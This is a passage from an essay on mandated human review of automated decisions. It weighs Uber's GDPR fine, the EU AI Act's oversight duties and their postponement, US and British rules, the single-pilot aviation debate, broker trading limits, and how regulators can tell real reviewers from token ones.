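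The count of 126 drivers covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud, so dividing the fine by it gives a misleading figure of €6.5 million per driver. Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, its denial doesn't cover the temporary ones, which are a separate part of the finding.

### Would a fine like this make a firm keep reviewers?

A firm that considers only money will keep its reviewers if

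saving per year × years < fine × chance of being caught × chance that the fine survives appeal × discount for delay

The table applies this to Uber. Most of the numbers are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in Europe | 120,000 | Dutch regulator, in *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations* |
| Suspicions or low ratings to review | One per driver per year | Assumed |
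| Cost of a review | €10 | Assumed: 15 minutes at €40 an hour |
| Years without reviewers | 5 | 2018 to 2022 |
| **Total saving** | **€6 million** | Calculated |
| Fine | €825 million | Actual |
| Chance that it survives appeal | 60% | Assumed |
| Delay before payment | 10 years | Assumed: from 2020, the middle of the period, to 2030 |
| Value of €1 after that delay | 46 cents | Calculated, at an assumed 8% a year |
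| **Expected cost of the fine, if caught** | **€229 million** | Calculated |

On these numbers, the expected fine exceeds the saving if the chance of being caught is above 2.6%. Removing reviewers may also save the firm time. If each suspected cheat cost Uber another €20 while awaiting review, the saving would rise to €18 million and the threshold to 7.9%.

The 60% is based on a cyber-risk firm's analysis of all GDPR fines up to May 2026, reported in PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026). Of €7.1 billion in fines, courts had annulled €761 million and companies were contesting about €2.1 billion more. The 60% would remain if every contested fine were annulled, which is probably too pessimistic. However, DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) notes successful appeals in most of the countries it covers. A Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine, without finding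 that Amazon had obeyed the law, because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent.

The chance of being caught is harder to estimate. The Dutch regulator imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land. Most of those cases were presumably minor, and a complaint from 171 organised drivers is much harder to ignore. But a firm deciding in 2018 whether to hire reviewers couldn't know that its drivers would organise.

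Uber would not have expected an €825 million fine either. If it had expected €10 million, the amount of its 2023 fine, that would have cost only €2.8 million after allowing for appeal and delay, even if it was certain to be caught. This is less than half of what it saved. The fine can therefore influence other firms' future decisions, but it came too late to influence Uber's original choice.

GDPR fines for fully automated decisions will influence large firms most. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, put the maximum at 4% of worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion for Uber in 2025. Uber's fine was 1.85% of its turnover. A lender with a turnover of €100 million that saved €1 million a year on human reviewers would save €5 million in five years and, at the same rate, pay a fine of €1.85 million. The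 GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million for smaller firms, but to exceed the lender's savings, a regulator would have to fine it more than 5% of its turnover, a far larger share than Uber was fined.

Uber says the fine is disproportionate. The economist Gary Becker's work on punishment in the 1960s suggests testing this by dividing the harm by the chance that the offender pays. Suppose that 126 drivers a year each wrongly lost €10,000, and that one in ten of the 120,000 yearly suspicions was false and cost the driver €150. The harm over five years would be about €15 million. After allowing for appeal and delay, the fine should be about €550 million if regulators catch one such firm in ten, and about €110 million if they catch half. By the first estimate, €825 million is high but not absurd. Any such test is rough because the authority did not say how much of the fine was for failing to inform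 drivers.

None of this money goes to the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The fine also makes it attractive to hire reviewers who do very little. Reviewing each suspicion for ten seconds would cost Uber about €13,000 a year instead of €1.2 million. Uber's risk of being fined would then depend on how closely regulators look at what the reviewers do.

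### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the user must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

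The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and dismissal, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and some insurance pricing. Ordinary payments and password resets are not on the list, and the credit category explicitly excludes fraud detection. The Act would therefore cover a system like Michigan's for unemployment benefits, but not an assistant like Meta's.

Even where it applies, Article 14 does not require anyone to look at every case. Bauer describes it as a duty to ensure that a person *can* override the system, and points out that a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as who was assigned and what training they had. A maker could install an effective stop button, and the organization using the system could still give one employee 3,000 cases a day. In draft guidelines from 2026, the European Commission says that adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category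 if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them six days earlier. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), including those used in employment and credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026).

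The delay can have effects long after it ends, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market before the starting date until their makers significantly change the design. Public authorities, however, must make their systems comply by 2030. A maker that expects oversight to be expensive therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

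### How large a promise will courts enforce?

Bauer argues that, until these duties begin, contracts will have to settle whether a capable person stands behind an AI service. A provider can pledge to pay if the service fails, but the pledge has to exceed the client's loss because the client can't always prove the failure. Bauer uses a September 2026 model to examine how large a pledge courts will enforce.

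Let m be the multiple of the actual loss that people expect a court to enforce. The pledge makes the client whole on average only if

m ≥ 1 / (θ × (1 − k))

θ is the basic chance of proving a failure, and k is the share of that chance lost because the checker and the AI share an underlying model and miss the same errors. If θ is 85% and k is a third, m must be at least 1.76.

The model assumes that every contract names the largest pledge the law could allow. A court enforces it in full if pledges of that kind would reassure clients at the multiple people currently expect, because the pledge then protects something real, namely the provider's ability to step in. Otherwise the court awards only the actual loss. The average multiple that courts enforce is then

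new m = 1 + λ × F(m)

F(m) is the share of cases in which m is high enough. λ (lambda) is the largest multiple of the actual loss that a court could add to that loss. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England, so a court there could enforce up to four times the loss.

The multiple m climbs to 4 if people initially expect more than 1.77 and sinks to 1 if they expect less. If they expect 1.9, for example, pledges work in about 38% of cases, so courts enforce 2.14 on average. This raises expectations, so pledges work in more cases and m keeps rising. If people expect only 1.5, pledges work in fewer than 1% of cases and courts enforce 1.02 on average, so m falls. Once m reaches 1, it stays there, because no pledge limited to the actual loss can work when proof is uncertain.

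Losing insurance can push a market past that threshold. If insurers withdraw and providers can pay only 1.5 times the value of a job, larger pledges are not believable and courts no longer see anything to protect. In the model, the market recovers if insurers return after one period, but if they return after three, m still falls to 1. When Bauer adds random changes in expectations, recovery becomes possible but can take an extremely long time.

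A computer has checked the core of the proof, so the doubt is about the assumptions. A judge normally asks whether the client in court had a good reason for the clause. A client who depended on having experts on standby might persuade the judge even if similar pledges had failed elsewhere, which would make the trap much weaker. The dividing line also depends on every contract naming the maximum. Bauer shows that if courts enforced only the multiple people expected, the dividing line would disappear, and expectations starting anywhere within the range of real cases would fall to 1.

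According to Bauer, avoiding the trap also costs no more than drafting a different contract. Instead of relying on a penalty, a hospital could buy expert standby as a separate service, with a fee and a right to inspect. This is sensible advice for two firms negotiating a contract, but the model doesn't cover regulators' fines, and it doesn't help a benefit claimant, who has no contract to redraft.

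### California, Britain and Washington

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025. It lets health insurers use AI to help review treatment requests, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups of patients. It may still approve requests, as in the asymmetric design described earlier.

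If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review of a refusal costs $12.50, while a 1.2-second review, the average reported at Cigna, costs 5 cents. California sets no minimum time for a review. To prevent rushed signatures, Arizona has required since July 2026 that the medical director review each refusal individually and use independent judgement. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Federal law overrides state laws like these for many large employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

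Britain relaxed its limits on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change to Article 22 of the GDPR. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let a firm decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision.

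Suppose there are 1,000 wrongful refusals. A mandatory reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 600. Under the British approach, people must ask for a human, and if they ask and succeed as often as in the earlier appeals example, the reviewer corrects 80. A mandatory reviewer who is tired and rushed and catches only 6% corrects 60. The British approach can therefore do better than a badly enforced mandate, and it costs much less. But it depends on people knowing their rights, and in a Dutch survey that PPC Land cites, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for a person.

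The United States has no general federal law that requires a human decision. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when an algorithm decides, but they don't need a person to make the decision. In privately run Medicare plans, a physician or another suitable health professional must review refusals based on medical necessity. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which makes the future of those laws less certain. The proposed SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of profiling that drives decisions about healthcare, housing or jobs.

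From January 2027, California's privacy rules will cover businesses that use software in place of human judgement for important decisions, such as those about lending, housing or jobs. These businesses will have to notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the software's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. One exception to the opt-out is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

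### One pilot or two

People in aviation have argued for years about whether to leave one pilot alone at the controls while a plane is cruising. Airlines carry three or four pilots on long flights so that they can take turns resting, and manufacturers wanted permission for the change so that airlines could carry one fewer. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research which found that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot at the controls is as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, would have nobody to catch mistakes, and would have to leave the controls to use the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency might be too groggy to help at once.

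The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that flying with a single pilot could save airlines about $15 billion a year. The cruise-only proposal would save less. Suppose the third pilot costs €200 an hour, so that the proposal saves €2,000 on a ten-hour flight, and a crash does €1.5 billion of harm. One extra crash in 750,000 flights would then cancel the saving. Simulator trials could not rule out such a small increase in risk.

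The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. In aviation, anyone who wants to remove the second pilot must show that safety won't suffer, which is so hard that the second pilot stays. A payment firm can remove its reviewers without any such proof. The aviation standard suits rare decisions with severe, permanent consequences, but it would be too strict for most payments, where a mistake costs thousands and the firm can measure its error rate within weeks.

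A second pilot is also a better check than most reviewers because she does part of the flying, can take over at once, and her own life is at risk if she misses something. A law doesn't create these conditions by requiring a tired clerk to review decisions on a screen.

### Automatic limits on trading

Stock trading is too fast for a person to approve each order. The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, instead requires brokers to have automatic controls. These must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. People set the limits, regularly review the controls and are accountable for them, because the chief executive must certify them every year. The penalty against Knight Capital was the first under this rule.

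A broker can weaken such a rule by setting very high limits or by using warnings that staff can dismiss. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally entered an order for $444 billion. A hard limit blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, a pop-up showed him 711 warnings, most of them visible only if he scrolled down, and he could dismiss it without reading them all. This request for human approval stopped none of the order, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled it. British regulators, applying their own rules, fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

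Limits could serve a similar purpose for AI agents that pay bills or reset passwords. A law could cap the total an agent may send to new payees in a day, or the number of accounts it may reset in an hour. An inspector could check in minutes whether an agent obeys either cap.

### Do mandates only produce token reviewers?

In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe and by shifting blame to the employee who signs. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before putting it into use.

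Much of the evidence on tired and hurried reviewers supports him. A mandate can also keep people making decisions that software makes better. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, software was better than people at blocking dangerous commands. Defenders of mandates reply that regulators can tell real review from token review by checking whether reviewers have the authority to overturn the software, how often they do so, and how long they take.

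The time spent on a review is the easiest thing to check. A logged average of 1.2 seconds proves that nobody read the file, but five minutes is much weaker evidence that someone did, since staff can pad the time. A minimum time is therefore useful for catching the worst firms, but meeting it is poor evidence of quality.

Authority is harder to check, because a reviewer may have it in her job description but not in practice. A regulator could ask whether she needs a manager's permission to disagree, whether disagreeing makes her targets harder to meet, and what happened to colleagues who overturned many decisions. The review that consultants proposed in Michigan would fail this test, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it.

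The overturn rate is the most tempting measure, but it means little without the catch rate, which a regulator can estimate by having an expert reread some of the decisions that reviewers left alone. Suppose reviewers correctly overturn 10 of every 1,000 refusals that the software proposes. The expert rereads 500 of the remaining refusals and finds 20 wrong, or 4%, which implies about 40 mistakes among the remaining 990. The catch rate is then

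correct overturns ÷ (correct overturns + mistakes left) = 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%

At €20 each, the 500 rereadings cost €10,000, a small sum for a large insurer. The test would also discourage firms from setting a quota for overturned decisions, because only correct reversals count. But somebody has to know the right answer, which is easier for a miscalculated benefit than for a borderline medical case.

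If reviewers catch only 20% of the software's mistakes, a law that only requires a reviewer lets the firm carry on. A better law would require the firm either to give its reviewers enough time to reach a set catch rate or to show, by the same rereading, that its software alone leaves no more mistakes than good reviewers would. Firms could then drop reviewers only where good review would not reduce mistakes. Regulators would have to audit results, which takes more staff and expertise than checking that somebody signed.
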